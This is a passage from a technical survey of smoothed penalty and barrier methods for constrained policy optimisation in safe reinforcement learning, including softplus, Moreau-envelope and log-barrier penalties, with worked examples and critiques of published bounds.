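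In the running example, U = 2 and s = 1, so with κ = 1.5 and δ = 0.1 the bound is 0.34, which is looser than the 1-norm bound. But it grows only as √m with the number of constraints m, and it still holds at κ = λ_max, where the 1-norm bound and the position formula both diverge. At κ = 1, the actual violation in the running example is 0.163, against a bound of 0.30. The factor log(1/δ) is needed in this case because, when κ = λ*, the sigmoid can reach λ(u)/κ only near its flat upper end. The equation then becomes roughly λ*·exp(−u/δ) = p″(0)·u, whose solution shrinks slightly more slowly than δ. Li and colleagues show that their rate is tight on a problem that is equivalent to m copies of the running example, up to a change of sign and a constant.

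In their earlier paper, on linear constraints, Li and colleagues bound the distance between the two solutions themselves. One bound, mδ·log(κ/(sδ)), grows only logarithmically with κ. This fits their report that weights far above the largest multiplier made little difference to their algorithms' performance in numerical tests.

The first two bounds apply to CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, but the 2-norm bound does not, because it requires strong convexity and the objective is linear. For neural policies, none of the three bounds is guaranteed because the problem is not convex.

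### A linear example with an exact answer

A linear example in the 2023 paper shows that the first two bounds have the right order of magnitude. The problem is to minimise x₁ + … + x_m subject to x_i ≥ 0 for every i. The solution is zero in every coordinate and every multiplier is 1. Each coordinate of the smoothed problem separates, leaving

x + κδ·log(1 + exp(−x/δ)).

Its derivative is zero when κσ(−x/δ) = 1, which gives x = δ·log(κ − 1).

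For κ between 1 and 2, this x is negative, so every constraint is violated by δ·log(1/(κ − 1)), and the total violation is mδ·log(1/(κ − 1)). Li and colleagues give the total as mδ·log(κ − 1), which is negative for these weights because it is missing a minus sign. Their conclusion that the violation is proportional to mδ still holds. They give the same expression for the objective gap, where the negative value is correct because violating the constraints lowers the objective below its constrained value.

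At κ = 1.5, the total violation is 0.69mδ and the 1-norm bound is 2.08mδ, three times as large. The position formula is exact here because loosening a limit has the same benefit at every u. At κ = 2 the violation disappears, and at κ = 3 every coordinate has 0.69δ of unused allowance.

### The remaining pull inside the limit

Softplus is positive everywhere, so it does not meet Belouadah and colleagues' definition of a penalty function, which must be zero wherever the constraint holds. When the constraint value g is well below the limit, the weight on the cost gradient is about κ·exp(g/δ). With κ = 3 and δ = 0.1, this weight is 0.020 at g = −0.5 and 0.00014 at g = −1.

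Softplus shifts the optimum noticeably when the best unconstrained policy is only slightly below the limit. If the constraint in the running example is x ≤ 2.2, the solution is x = 2, but softplus with κ = 3 and δ = 0.1 moves the optimum to x = 1.88.

These small pulls can add up when a policy has many cost limits. A hundred constraints that are 5δ from their limits each contribute 0.0067κ, for a total of 0.67κ if their gradients point the same way. As δ tends to zero, the pull of every non-binding constraint vanishes. Li and colleagues use this to show that the objective gap eventually scales with the number of binding constraints rather than with m.

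### Softplus penalties in policy training

Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization (EPO), by Gao and colleagues, applies a softplus penalty to expected cumulative cost. Its smoothing term is log(1 + exp(g)), so the smoothing width is fixed at 1. EPO normalises g over the samples in its buffer, so the amount of real cost that this width represents changes with the data.

EPO also varies the penalty weight. It multiplies the softplus by exp(g)/μ, where μ is a parameter it lowers during training, and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Near the limit, the weight on the cost gradient is therefore exp(g)·σ(g)/μ. At g = 0 this is 1/(2μ), the same as for a plain softplus with κ = 1/μ, so the policy settles on the limit when 1/μ = 2λ*. Above the limit, the weight keeps growing with g. Even if it is too low at the limit, it can therefore become large enough to stop the violation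 from increasing, which avoids the plain softplus's worst failure.

Lowering μ can also push the policy too far inside the limit. Gao and colleagues prove that the unsmoothed penalty gives the constrained solution once 1/μ exceeds the largest multiplier. With the smoothed penalty, if λ(u) stays near λ*, the policy settles at about u = ½·log(μλ*) for small μ, so each hundredfold cut in μ moves it another 2.3 normalised units inside the limit. For the version they implement, Gao and colleagues claim only that the policy converges to the feasible region, which is consistent with this result. Convergence to the best feasible policy would also require the width to shrink.

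*Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025), which trains a policy to quote option prices, also uses a softplus to smooth penalties for price surfaces that would permit arbitrage. The paper cites the softplus's slope, which stays between 0 and 1, as one reason the gradients remain bounded. The hinge's slope has the same bound, but the softplus also makes the slope continuous.

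Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used CELU, a function closely related to the softplus. It equals g above the limit and α·(exp(g/α) − 1) below it. They wanted to reward a policy for staying below the limit, but with a reward that levels off so that the policy does not become too conservative. The slope at the limit is 1, twice that of the softplus, and the optimum is near u = −α·log(κ/λ*). In a convex problem, any κ ≥ λ* therefore gives a feasible optimum. With κ = 1.5 and α = 0.1, the optimum in the running example is 0.037 below the limit, whereas the softplus optimum was 0.054 above it.

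Hazra and colleagues also state a theorem that the limit of their policies solves the constrained problem whenever κ is at least the largest multiplier. With one binding constraint, the optimality equation contradicts this for every κ above λ*. In the running example, CELU leaves 0.100 unused at κ = 3. Their second theorem, a worst-case error bound, does include a term for the return lost to the penalty, and that term grows with both κ and α.

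*SNAPO* (2026), which trains policies by differentiating through a simulator, acknowledges that smoothing lets gradients cross the constraint boundary but shifts the optimum. Its penalty squares a different smooth hinge, which is ½(g + √(g² + 1/50)) if the paper's smooth ReLU follows its formula for a smooth maximum. At the constraint boundary, g = 0, the slope of this squared penalty is only about 0.07 times its weight. In a convex problem, the weight would therefore have to be about 14 times λ* before the optimum became feasible, compared with twice λ* for the softplus.

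## The Moreau envelope, of the penalty and of the whole objective

The softplus penalty has a nonzero gradient even when the policy is inside the limit. The Moreau envelope, another standard way to round a corner, keeps the hinge flat on the feasible side. It can also smooth the entire penalised objective. When the limit binds, smoothing only the hinge always leaves some violation. Smoothing the whole objective eliminates that violation, but each training step requires much more computation.

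### The envelope and the proximal point

For a function φ and a parameter μ > 0, the Moreau envelope of φ at a point z is

M_μφ(z) = minimum over y of φ(y) + ‖y − z‖²/(2μ).

The y that attains this minimum is the proximal point of z, written prox_μφ(z). It is a compromise between a low value of φ and a short distance from z. A small μ puts a large weight on distance, so the proximal point stays near z and the envelope stays near φ.

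For the hinge φ(y) = max(0, y) with μ = 0.3, moving a distance d from z = 0.5 towards zero lowers the hinge by d and raises the quadratic term to d²/0.6. The sum of the two terms is smallest at d = 0.3, which gives a proximal point of 0.2 and an envelope value of 0.35. From z = 0.2, a move of 0.3 would pass the corner at zero, below which the hinge is flat, so the proximal point is 0 and the envelope value is about 0.067. At z = −0.4 the hinge is already zero, so the proximal point is z itself and the envelope is zero.

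For a convex φ the envelope is differentiable even where φ has a corner. Boţ and Hendrich (2018), in *A variable smoothing algorithm for solving convex optimization problems*, give its gradient as

∇M_μφ(z) = (z − prox_μφ(z))/μ

and note that this gradient changes at a rate of at most 1/μ. In the example the slopes at 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 are 1, 0.67 and 0. A gradient step of size μ on the envelope therefore lands exactly on the proximal point, as Boţ and Böhm (2019), in *Variable smoothing for convex optimization problems using stochastic gradients*, point out. They also show that if the slope of φ never exceeds L, the envelope lies below φ by at most μL²/2.

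### Smoothing the hinge alone

Repeating the calculation for every constraint value g gives the smoothed hinge, which is Ito and Takeuchi's rounded hinge with width μ:

- h_μ(g) = 0 for g ≤ 0
- h_μ(g) = g²/(2μ) for 0 ≤ g ≤ μ
- h_μ(g) = g − μ/2 for g ≥ μ.

The penalty's Moreau envelope also equals the maximum of r·g − μr²/2 over r between 0 and 1. This is Nesterov's construction with a quadratic term in place of the entropy that produces the softplus.

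Training minimises f(θ) + κ·h_μ(g(θ)). The weight on the cost gradient is κg/μ, clipped to the range [0, κ]. With a cost limit of 25, κ = 20 and μ = 1, the weight is 0 at a measured cost of 24.9, 2 at 25.1, and 20 at 26 or above.

This helps when the constraint value is only an estimate. An error of e in the estimate changes the weight by at most κe/μ, even at the limit. Liu and Xu (2025) adopt the smoothed hinge for this reason in *A SPIDER-Type Stochastic Subgradient Method for Expectation-Constrained Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*. Their theory also allows the softplus, but they prefer the smoothed hinge because its gradient is simpler to compute.

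On the curved part, the optimality equation is

κu/μ = λ(u).

This is the equation for a quadratic penalty with weight κ/μ, so the earlier results for that penalty apply here. In a convex problem with κ ≥ λ*, the optimum lies on the curved part. Its violation is at most μλ*/κ, and is close to that bound when the smoothing is light. In the running example, κ = 1.5 and μ = 0.3 give a quadratic weight of 5, so the violation is again 1/6.

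The linear part of the smoothed hinge keeps the gradient bounded. The slope of a quadratic penalty grows with the violation, so it can be large for a policy that starts far above the limit, while the slope of the smoothed hinge never exceeds κ. As with the softplus, this bound is a problem only when κ is below λ*.

A high weight distorts the optimum less with the smoothed hinge than with the softplus. At κ = 20 and μ = 0.3, the smoothed hinge puts the optimum 0.015 over the limit, whereas the softplus with κ = 20 and δ = 0.1 leaves 0.269 of the allowance unused. If the constraint in the running example is x ≤ 2.2, which does not bind, the smoothed hinge keeps the optimum at x = 2, whereas the softplus moves it to 1.88.

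With several binding limits, every cost ends up over its limit, by about μλ_i*/κ when the smoothing is light. The violation is therefore largest for the limit with the largest multiplier, which is the one where a small violation raises the return most. For the robot with a collision multiplier of 4 and an energy multiplier of 1, a weight of κ = 8 gives violations of about μ/2 for collisions and μ/8 for energy.

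The order of weighting and smoothing also matters. The penalty above is κ times the envelope of the hinge. The envelope of the weighted hinge, κ·max(0, g), is a different function, with slope g/μ up to a ceiling of κ. Its violation is about μλ*, and raising κ above λ* does not reduce it. It differs from the weighted hinge by up to κ²μ/2, by Boţ and Böhm's bound with L = κ, compared with κμ/2 for the version used here. So a smoothing width copied from a paper that uses the other convention will give the wrong violation.

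### The linear-quadratic penalty

The smoothed hinge predates its use in machine learning. In *Parallel Optimization*, Censor and Zenios (1997) call it the linear-quadratic penalty and use it to split large convex problems into pieces that different processors can solve. Pinar and Zenios study quadratic smoothing of exact penalties in *On Smoothing Exact Penalty Functions for Convex Constrained Optimization*.

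With m constraints, smoothing lowers the penalised objective by at most mκμ/2 at any point. From this Censor and Zenios derive a bound on the change in the objective itself. If no violation exceeds μ, then

0 ≤ f(θ*) − f(θ_μ) ≤ mκμ,

where θ_μ minimises the smoothed problem. In the running example with κ = 1.5 and μ = 0.3, the bound is 0.45 and the actual difference is 0.153. As with the softplus, the bound grows with κ, but here the actual difference shrinks. For one constraint in a convex problem it is at most λ* times the violation, or μλ*²/κ, which gives 0.2 in this case.

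Censor and Zenios first claim that, for any weight κ, the smoothed minimum is within mκμ/2 of the penalised objective at θ*. In the running example with κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the difference is 0.2, which exceeds the claimed bound of 0.075. The derivation needs κ to be large enough for the unsmoothed hinge to be exact, a condition they add in a later proposition in the same chapter.

In a convex problem with one constraint, κ = λ* is enough to keep the violation within μ. With m > 1 constraints, Censor and Zenios prove that every violation stays within μ if κ is 1 + √m times a number that exceeds every multiplier. They use L for m and write the factor as (1 − L)/(1 − √L), which simplifies to 1 + √L.

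The dual problem gives a lower threshold. Minimising with the smoothed hinge is equivalent to maximising

q(λ) − (μ/(2κ))·‖λ‖² over 0 ≤ λ_i ≤ κ.

The squared term is the regulariser from a quadratic penalty with weight κ/μ, and the ceiling comes from the hinge. Let λ̃ be the solution, and suppose κ is at least as large as every λ_i*, so that λ* is feasible. Since λ* maximises q, λ̃ can do at least as well on the regularised objective only if ‖λ̃‖ ≤ ‖λ*‖. If κ also exceeds ‖λ*‖, no λ̃_i reaches the ceiling. Every violation is then below μ, and the Euclidean norm of the violations is at most μ‖λ*‖/κ. For the robot with multipliers 4 and 1, this requires a weight above 4.1, whereas the book's threshold is 9.7.

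Censor and Zenios's algorithm uses μ to test whether the weight κ is large enough. After each minimisation, it compares the largest violation with μ. If the violation is larger, the algorithm multiplies κ by a constant above 1 and keeps μ. Otherwise it keeps κ and sets μ to a fixed fraction of the largest violation, until μ falls below a chosen tolerance. The test is sound for a convex problem with one constraint, because a violation above μ can then occur only when κ is below λ*. Censor and Zenios advise against taking μ to zero, because that would bring the corner back.

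### Smoothing the whole objective

Now let F(θ) = f(θ) + κ·max(0, g(θ)) be the penalised objective with the original hinge, and take the envelope of F itself:

M(θ) = minimum over y of F(y) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2η).

Here the distance is between parameter vectors, whereas in the smoothed hinge it is between constraint values. The smoothing parameter therefore has different units, so I write it as η.

In the running example with κ = 1.5 and η = 0.3, every starting point between 0.7 and 1.15 has 1 as its proximal point. On that interval the full envelope is 0.5 + (x − 1)²/0.6, a parabola with its minimum exactly at the limit, x = 1. Smoothing only the hinge with the same κ and η moved the minimum to 7/6.

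To prove that the full envelope keeps the minimisers, suppose F has a minimiser and let F* be the lowest value of F. Choosing y = θ in the definition shows that M(θ) ≤ F(θ). Also, M(θ) ≥ F*, because F(y) is at least F* and the distance term is nonnegative.

- If θ minimises F, then F* ≤ M(θ) ≤ F(θ) = F*, so θ minimises M.
- If θ minimises M, then M(θ) = F*, so its proximal point y satisfies F(y) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2η) = F*. This is possible only if y = θ and F(θ) = F*, so θ minimises F.

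The argument holds without convexity or a small η, provided a proximal point exists. Therefore, if κ is above the exactness threshold, the minimisers of M are the solutions of the constrained problem.

The same theorem applies to the hinge alone, but it does not help there. The smoothed hinge keeps the hinge's minimisers, which are all constraint values g ≤ 0, but f is outside the envelope and pulls the optimum over the limit. Smoothing f separately does not fix this. Boţ and Hendrich replace both terms of their objective with their own envelopes, and doing this in the running example, with a parameter of 0.3 for each, still leaves a violation of 0.133. They acknowledge that with fixed smoothing their method reaches only a preset accuracy and may never converge to the true optimal value.

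The table shows the violation in the running example for the three versions, all with a parameter of 0.3.

| Weight κ | κ × envelope of hinge | Envelope of κ × hinge | Envelope of whole objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.231 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.231 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.231 | 0 |

Below the threshold of 1, the full envelope has the same violation as the unsmoothed hinge, because it preserves the hinge's minimisers whether or not they are feasible.

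### The price of a gradient

Computing one gradient of the full envelope requires finding a proximal point by minimising F plus a quadratic, and this subproblem still contains the corner. Solving it exactly helps a lot. In the running example, gradient steps of size η = 0.3 then go from x = 0 to 0.46, 0.82 and exactly 1, where they stay. But for a policy, each step requires solving a penalised training problem.

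A cheaper approximation replaces f and g in the subproblem with their linear approximations at the current θ. The solution is then an ordinary gradient step of size η along −(∇f + w∇g), with

w = (g − η·∇f·∇g)/(η‖∇g‖²), clipped to between 0 and κ.

At a constrained optimum on the limit, g = 0 and ∇f = −λ*∇g, so w = λ* and the step is zero. For the delivery robot at speed 1.2, with κ = 20 and a step size of 0.05, the plain gradient step reduced the speed to 0.38. With w = 7.6, the step here reduces it to exactly 1.

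This weight uses the gradients of both f and g, as do the differentiable exact penalties that Burke mentions, and it shares their weakness. It divides the measured constraint value by η, so an error of 0.1 in that value changes w by 2 in the robot example.

### Weakly convex objectives

The proximal point may not be unique when F is not convex, and the full envelope can then have corners of its own. To see why, expand the square in the definition:

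M(θ) = ‖θ‖²/(2η) − maximum over y of [ y·θ/η − F(y) − ‖y‖²/(2η) ].

The maximum is a convex function of θ. If only one y attains it, its gradient at θ is y/η, so ∇M(θ) = (θ − y)/η, as in the convex case. If two different y attain it, M has a corner at θ.

A function F is ρ-weakly convex if F(y) + (ρ/2)‖y‖² is convex, which limits how sharply F can curve downwards. When η < 1/ρ, the function F(y) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2η) is the sum of a convex function and a quadratic with positive curvature 1/η − ρ. Its minimiser is therefore unique, so M is differentiable everywhere.

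The earlier nonconvex example, f = −θ² for θ between 0 and 2 with the limit at θ = 1, shows how gradient descent on M can fail when η is too large. Let κ = 3.2, just above the value of 3 needed for the penalty to be exact. Here ρ = 2, so η must be below ½. With η = 1, the point θ = 1.7 has two proximal points, 1 and 2, and the slope of M jumps there from 0.7 to −0.3. The global minimum of M is still at θ = 1, as the proof guarantees, but gradient descent started above 1.7 moves away from that minimum.

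Reducing η removes the corner but leaves the unsafe local minimum at θ = 2. This is because, when η < 1/ρ, the gradient of M is zero exactly where θ is its own proximal point, and these points are exactly the stationary points of F.

Liu and Xu give the weak convexity constant of the penalised objective F as ρ = ρ_f + κmρ_g, where f is ρ_f-weakly convex and each of the m constraint functions is ρ_g-weakly convex. A large penalty weight κ therefore requires a small η. With ρ_f = 2, ρ_g = 1, one constraint and κ = 20, η has to be below 0.045. If the constraint functions are convex, ρ_g is zero and ρ does not depend on κ.

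For a neural policy, weak convexity is plausible when the network is smooth and its parameters stay in a bounded region, although the constant ρ is usually unknown. ReLU networks have corners and can fail the condition for every ρ. A simple example is −|y|, because adding a quadratic, however large, cannot make its upward-pointing corner convex.

### Where each envelope appears

Liu and Xu use both envelopes. Their algorithm trains with the smoothed hinge and never computes a proximal point of the objective. They use the full envelope of the smoothed objective only in their proofs, to measure progress. The ordinary gradient is a poor measure of progress near a corner. In the running example with the plain hinge and κ = 1.5, the slope at x = 1.01 is 0.51, although the solution is 0.01 away. The slope of the full envelope there is 0.033.

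They prove that if the gradient of the full envelope is small enough, the current parameters lie within ε of a point that nearly solves the constrained problem. At that point the violation, the error in complementary slackness and the distance from stationarity are each at most ε. Among other conditions, κ has to exceed a ratio of gradient bounds much like the L/c in Abbasov's local result, and μ can be at most ε/κ. The formula μλ*/κ for the violation suggests that a width μ of about εκ/λ* would be enough to keep the violation below ε. The bound ε/κ is stricter because it also has to limit the error in complementary slackness, and the multiplier in their proof can be as large as κ.

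The experiments cover classification with fairness constraints and with limits on the loss for particular classes. The algorithm does not carry over directly to policy optimization, because it assumes that samples come from a fixed distribution, whereas the trajectories in reinforcement learning depend on the policy that generates them.

*MoSSP* (Li, Cui and Wang, 2026) comes closer to using the full envelope for training. It smooths a penalised objective for problems with equality constraints, and replaces the exact solution of each subproblem with a single stochastic proximal-gradient step. Part of the objective is the negative of a convex function, so the method takes that convex function's envelope separately and subtracts it. The paper mentions safety in reinforcement learning only as one source of nonconvex constraints.

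None of the policy-training methods described so far uses either envelope, though others may. P3O's update somewhat resembles a proximal step, since it lowers a hinge-penalised objective while keeping the new policy near the old one. But P3O limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence by stopping early, with no squared distance in the objective, and it builds its surrogate objective from a single batch. The proof that the full envelope keeps the minimisers therefore does not apply to P3O.

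## The log barrier and its linear extension

The softplus and the smoothed hinge both start from the hinge, so both need a penalty weight κ that is large enough. The logarithmic barrier has no κ, because it smooths a harsher penalty, an infinite wall at the limit. For a constraint value g below zero it is

ψ_t(g) = −(1/t)·log(−g),

and it is undefined at g = 0 and above. As the barrier parameter t grows, the function tends to zero at every fixed g below the limit, while still rising to infinity at the limit itself. The penalty it approaches is zero for a safe policy and infinite for an unsafe one.

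### Where the optimum lands

The slope of the barrier is 1/(t·|g|), so the optimality equation is

1/(t·|u|) = λ(u).

Replacing λ(u) with λ* gives an unused allowance of about 1/(tλ*). In a convex problem, this is an upper bound, because λ(u) is at least λ* on the safe side. The slope takes every positive value between far inside the limit and the limit, so it can match any λ*, and t doesn't have to exceed a threshold.

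In the running example, minimising ½(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the unused allowance a = −u satisfies a(1 + a) = 1/t. With t = 10, a is 0.092, compared with an estimate of 0.1. The objective is 0.596, which is 0.096 above the constrained minimum of 0.5.

A short argument bounds this loss for any convex problem with m constraints. Let θ_t minimise f plus the m barriers, and let λ̃_i = 1/(t·|g_i(θ_t)|) be the slope of the i-th barrier there. The gradient of f + Σλ̃_i·g_i is then zero at θ_t. In a convex problem this makes θ_t a minimiser of the Lagrangian with multipliers λ̃, so the dual function at λ̃ is

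q(λ̃) = f(θ_t) + Σλ̃_i·g_i(θ_t) = f(θ_t) − m/t,

because each product λ̃_i·g_i equals −1/t. The dual function never exceeds f(θ*), so

0 ≤ f(θ_t) − f(θ*) ≤ m/t.

In the running example with t = 10, q(λ̃) = 0.496 and f(θ_t) = 0.596. They differ by exactly 0.1, and the true optimum of 0.5 lies between them.

Minimising with one barrier is equivalent, up to a constant, to maximising q(λ) + (1/t)·log λ in the dual problem. The log term always increases the multiplier λ, here from 1 to 1.092, whereas the quadratic penalty moves it towards zero and the softplus moves it towards κ/2.

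Unlike the hinge-based penalties, the barrier gives the same optimal policy whatever units the cost is measured in, because changing the units multiplies g by a constant and so only adds a constant to log(−g). The choice of t therefore depends only on the scale of the return, and 1/t is roughly the return given up for each binding limit. For the robot with a collision multiplier of 4 and an energy multiplier of 1, setting t = 20 leaves about 0.0125 of the collision allowance and 0.05 of the energy allowance unused. Each margin lowers the return by about 0.05, because the smaller margin belongs to the limit with the larger multiplier.

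The drawback is that the barrier noticeably moves the optimum even when the constraint is far from binding. Inside the limit, the barrier's gradient fades only as 1/|g|, while the softplus gradient fades exponentially. If the constraint in the running example is x ≤ 3, a barrier with t = 10 moves the optimum from 2 to 1.91, while the softplus with κ = 3 and δ = 0.1 moves it by about 0.0001. If the constraint is x ≤ 2.2, the barrier moves the optimum to 1.77 and the softplus moves it to 1.88.

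### Interior-point Policy Optimization

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought the barrier to policy training. Their algorithm, Interior-point Policy Optimization, adds one barrier per cost limit to PPO's clipped objective. In the notation used here it minimises

L_R(θ) − (1/t)·Σ log(d_i − J_Ci(π_θ)),

where L_R is the clipped reward term that P3O also uses. As in PPO, each iteration works from a fresh batch of trajectories. IPO also computes the constraint values from that batch, and then takes a first-order step on the combined objective. The pseudocode gives no formula for the gradient of expected cost. The usual policy-gradient formula, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages, would supply one.

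The weight on the cost gradient is 1/(t·|g|). With a cost limit of 25 and t = 20, it is 0.05 at an expected cost of 24, 0.5 at 24.9 and 5 at 24.99. So the correction starts well before the limit, where P3O's hinge applies none, and grows without bound as the expected cost approaches the limit.

Liu and colleagues found that a larger t gave higher reward and higher cost, but slower convergence. Because both reward and cost rise with t, they recommend a binary search, which needs about log N trials if it starts from a large value N. Each trial is a training run. In practice they start with t equal to the largest discounted return and keep one value per task, even when the cost limit changes. This fits the theory, since t depends on the scale of the return. They describe the search as looking for a feasible t, but every t is feasible at the exact optimum of the barrier problem, so if some values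 give unsafe policies, the cause must be sampling error or unfinished optimisation.

### What the m/t theorem covers

Liu and colleagues state that the gap between the constrained optimum and IPO's objective is at most m/t. IPO's objective includes the barrier terms, but their proof, which follows the duality argument above, bounds only the gap in L_R. In the running example with t = 10, the barrier term adds 0.239 to the gap, bringing it to 0.335, more than three times the bound.

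More seriously, the proof, like P3O's exactness proof, infers from a zero gradient that the policy minimises the Lagrangian, which may not hold without convexity. In the earlier example, f = −θ² for θ between 0 and 2, and the limit is at θ = 1. With t = 10, the barrier problem has its global minimum at θ = 0.947, where the gradient is zero. But at the corresponding multiplier this point maximises the Lagrangian, and the loss is 0.103, slightly above the bound of 0.1. Gradient descent can do far worse, because if it starts below θ = 0.053 and takes small steps, it ends at θ = 0, where the loss is 1.

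In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, an m/t bound does hold for the return if the optimisation covers all policies, because return and cost are both linear in the visit frequencies. IPO's proof uses L_R rather than this linear structure. In such a problem, L_R is convex in the action probabilities, but expected cost generally is not.

The bound also concerns the surrogate objective, which IPO rebuilds from each batch. It limits the loss from a single update if the optimiser solves that update's problem exactly, but the pseudocode takes only one gradient step. It would be more useful to know the loss in return if training converges. Clipping has no effect at the start of an update, so the gradient of L_R there is the ordinary policy gradient, up to scale. If IPO converges, it therefore converges to a stationary point of return plus barrier, where the formula for the unused allowance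 applies to the extent that it holds without convexity.

The barrier's effect on the return depends on the scale of L_R, which averages advantages over time steps. Changes in L_R are about 1−γ times the changes in return, by the identity behind P3O's factor of 1−γ. The barrier term has no such factor, so the effective barrier parameter for the return is about (1−γ)t, and each binding limit lowers the return by about 1/((1−γ)t). With γ = 0.99 and t = 50, that is 2 units of return rather than 1/t = 0.02. Rescaling the advantages, as many PPO implementations do, would change this figure.

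### The need for a feasible start

The logarithm is defined only for policies strictly inside the limit, and a randomly initialised policy may not be. In Point Gather, one of IPO's test tasks, a simulated agent collects apples and should avoid bombs. The initial policy hits about 0.8 bombs per run, while the limit in the main experiment is 0.1. Liu and colleagues give no rule for what IPO does when the policy starts over the limit. The weight formula, −1/(tg), turns negative once g is positive, so code that kept applying it would train the policy to exceed the limit by more.

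*Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard remedy, a preliminary phase that lowers the largest constraint value until it is below zero. With one cost limit, this means training the policy to reduce cost and ignore reward. With several limits, finding a feasible network is itself a hard constrained problem, as Kervadec and colleagues point out.

A feasible start isn't enough either, since a gradient step can cross the constraint boundary. In the running example with t = 10, gradient descent from x = 0 with a step size of 0.3 visits 0.57, 0.93, 0.83 and then 1.006, where the barrier is undefined. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024) developed LB-SGD for systems that must stay safe while they learn, in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The CMDP algorithm in *A safe exploration approach to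 constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) is based on LB-SGD and sets its step size using confidence bounds on the constraint values.

Sampling noise causes the same problem for a policy that is safe. Suppose t = 20 and λ* = 0.5, so that the expected cost at the optimum is about 0.1 below the limit. If the estimate of expected cost has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, it will exceed the limit in about 46% of batches, and the update will be undefined. A smaller t makes this less frequent by keeping the expected cost further below the limit, but it also reduces return.

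### The linear extension

Kervadec and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the steep end of the barrier with a straight line:

- ψ̃_t(g) = −(1/t)·log(−g) for g ≤ −1/t²
- ψ̃_t(g) = t·g − (1/t)·log(1/t²) + 1/t for g > −1/t².

The log barrier has a slope of t at g = −1/t², and the line continues from there with the same slope. The penalty therefore has a finite value and a useful gradient for every policy, including unsafe ones. The function is only once continuously differentiable, because its second derivative drops from t³ to zero at the join, although Kervadec and colleagues call it twice-differentiable.

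The extended barrier is finite at the boundary, so feasibility again depends on a threshold. The boundary slope is t, so by the slope test the optimum in a convex problem is feasible exactly when t ≥ λ*. The parameter t now sets both how sharply the barrier bends and the largest weight the cost gradient can have, as κ does for the hinge. The delivery robot, whose λ* is 4, drives at speed 1.5 with t = 3, the same speed as with a hinge of weight 3.

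The table gives the constraint value u at the optimum of the running example, where λ* = 1. Negative values are unused allowance.

| t | Log barrier | Linear extension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.618 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.541 | −0.200 |
| 2 | −0.366 | −0.366 |
| 10 | −0.092 | −0.092 |

Once t is somewhat above λ*, the optimum lies on the logarithmic part and the two functions agree. Below that, the extension behaves like a hinge. In this example, the cost at the extension's optimum therefore falls until t is about 1.47 and then rises. A binary search of the kind used with IPO could move in the wrong direction if it starts with t too small.

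The extension also depends on the units of cost. Counting collisions in hundreds instead of singly shrinks g by a factor of 100 and increases λ* by the same factor, so a value of t that was well above λ* may no longer be above it. Kervadec and colleagues start with t = 5 and multiply it by 1.1 after each pass through the data, so t eventually exceeds any finite λ*.

They show that the m/t bound also holds for the extension. If λ̃_i is the slope of the extension at the i-th constraint value, then λ̃_i·g_i is never below −1/t. On the logarithmic part, this product equals −1/t. On the linear part, it equals t·g_i, which is at least −1/t up to the constraint limit and positive beyond it. Summing over the constraints gives f(θ_t) − q(λ̃) ≤ m/t. If θ_t is feasible and the problem is convex, f(θ_t) is therefore at most m/t above the optimum.

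The inequality still holds for an infeasible θ_t, so it does not establish safety. With t = 0.5 in the running example, the objective is 0.125 and q(λ̃) is 0.375, so the difference is −0.25, which is below the bound of 2 even though the point exceeds the limit by 0.5. Kervadec and colleagues therefore present the bound as a certificate for feasible solutions only, and unlike Liu and colleagues, they restrict it to convex problems.

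Without convexity, t ≥ λ* does not guarantee a safe optimum. In the example f = −θ², λ* is 2. With the extension at t = 2.5, the penalised objective has a local minimum of −0.01 at θ = 0.724, but it is −0.37 at θ = 2, so the global minimum is again at the largest possible violation. The true barrier excludes θ = 2 for every t.

The barrier has a gradient even when a constraint is satisfied, which can help when constraints compete. With a quadratic penalty, a satisfied constraint contributes no gradient, so an update that repairs one constraint can break another. Kervadec and colleagues tested this on prostate segmentation in magnetic resonance images. They trained with constraints derived from a bounding box, some of which favour marking everything and others nothing. The extension reached a Dice score of 0.813, where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct region, while a penalty and two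 Lagrangian methods all scored 0.000. With a constraint on region size and a few labelled points, the gap was much smaller. The extension scored 0.823 and the better Lagrangian method scored 0.790. These constraints apply to each image separately and can be evaluated without sampling noise, so the result does not transfer directly to constraints on expected cost.

### Relaxed barriers in predictive control

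Control engineers had already extended the barrier for a similar reason. In model predictive control, a controller plans over a short horizon, applies the first action and then plans again. A disturbance or a faulty sensor reading can put the system outside its constraints, where the log barrier, and therefore the planning problem, is undefined. Feller and Ebenbauer (2015), in *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems*, therefore extend the barrier beyond the constraint set with a smooth penalty. They contrast this with penalty methods for soft constraints, which usually need a nonsmooth or exact penalty to guarantee strict constraint satisfaction.

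A separate relaxation parameter sets where the extension begins, independently of t. A straight-line extension starting at g = −r has slope 1/(tr), and the optimum in a convex problem is feasible exactly when this slope is at least λ*. Kervadec's version is the case r = 1/t². Choosing r freely allows a moderate t, which keeps the curve gentle, together with a steep slope at the constraint limit.

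A quadratic extension can match the curvature of the barrier as well as its slope. Its slope for g above −r is

(g + 2r)/(t·r²),

which is 2/(tr) at the limit, twice that of the straight line, and keeps growing. If the boundary slope is below λ*, a convex problem has a violation of at most t·r²·λ* − 2r. With t = 10 and r = 0.5, the running example ends 0.43 over the limit with the quadratic extension and 0.8 over with the straight one. Shrinking r to 0.1 makes the optimum feasible with either.

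Feller and Ebenbauer also derive upper bounds on how far the controlled system can exceed its limits. The bounds depend on the relaxation parameter and the starting state. Because the relaxed barrier grows without limit, a bound on the planner's total objective also bounds every violation. This argument works for linear systems with known dynamics and a planner that solves a convex problem. Policy training usually lacks the guaranteed bound on the penalised objective that the argument needs.

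### CSAC-LB's shifted barrier

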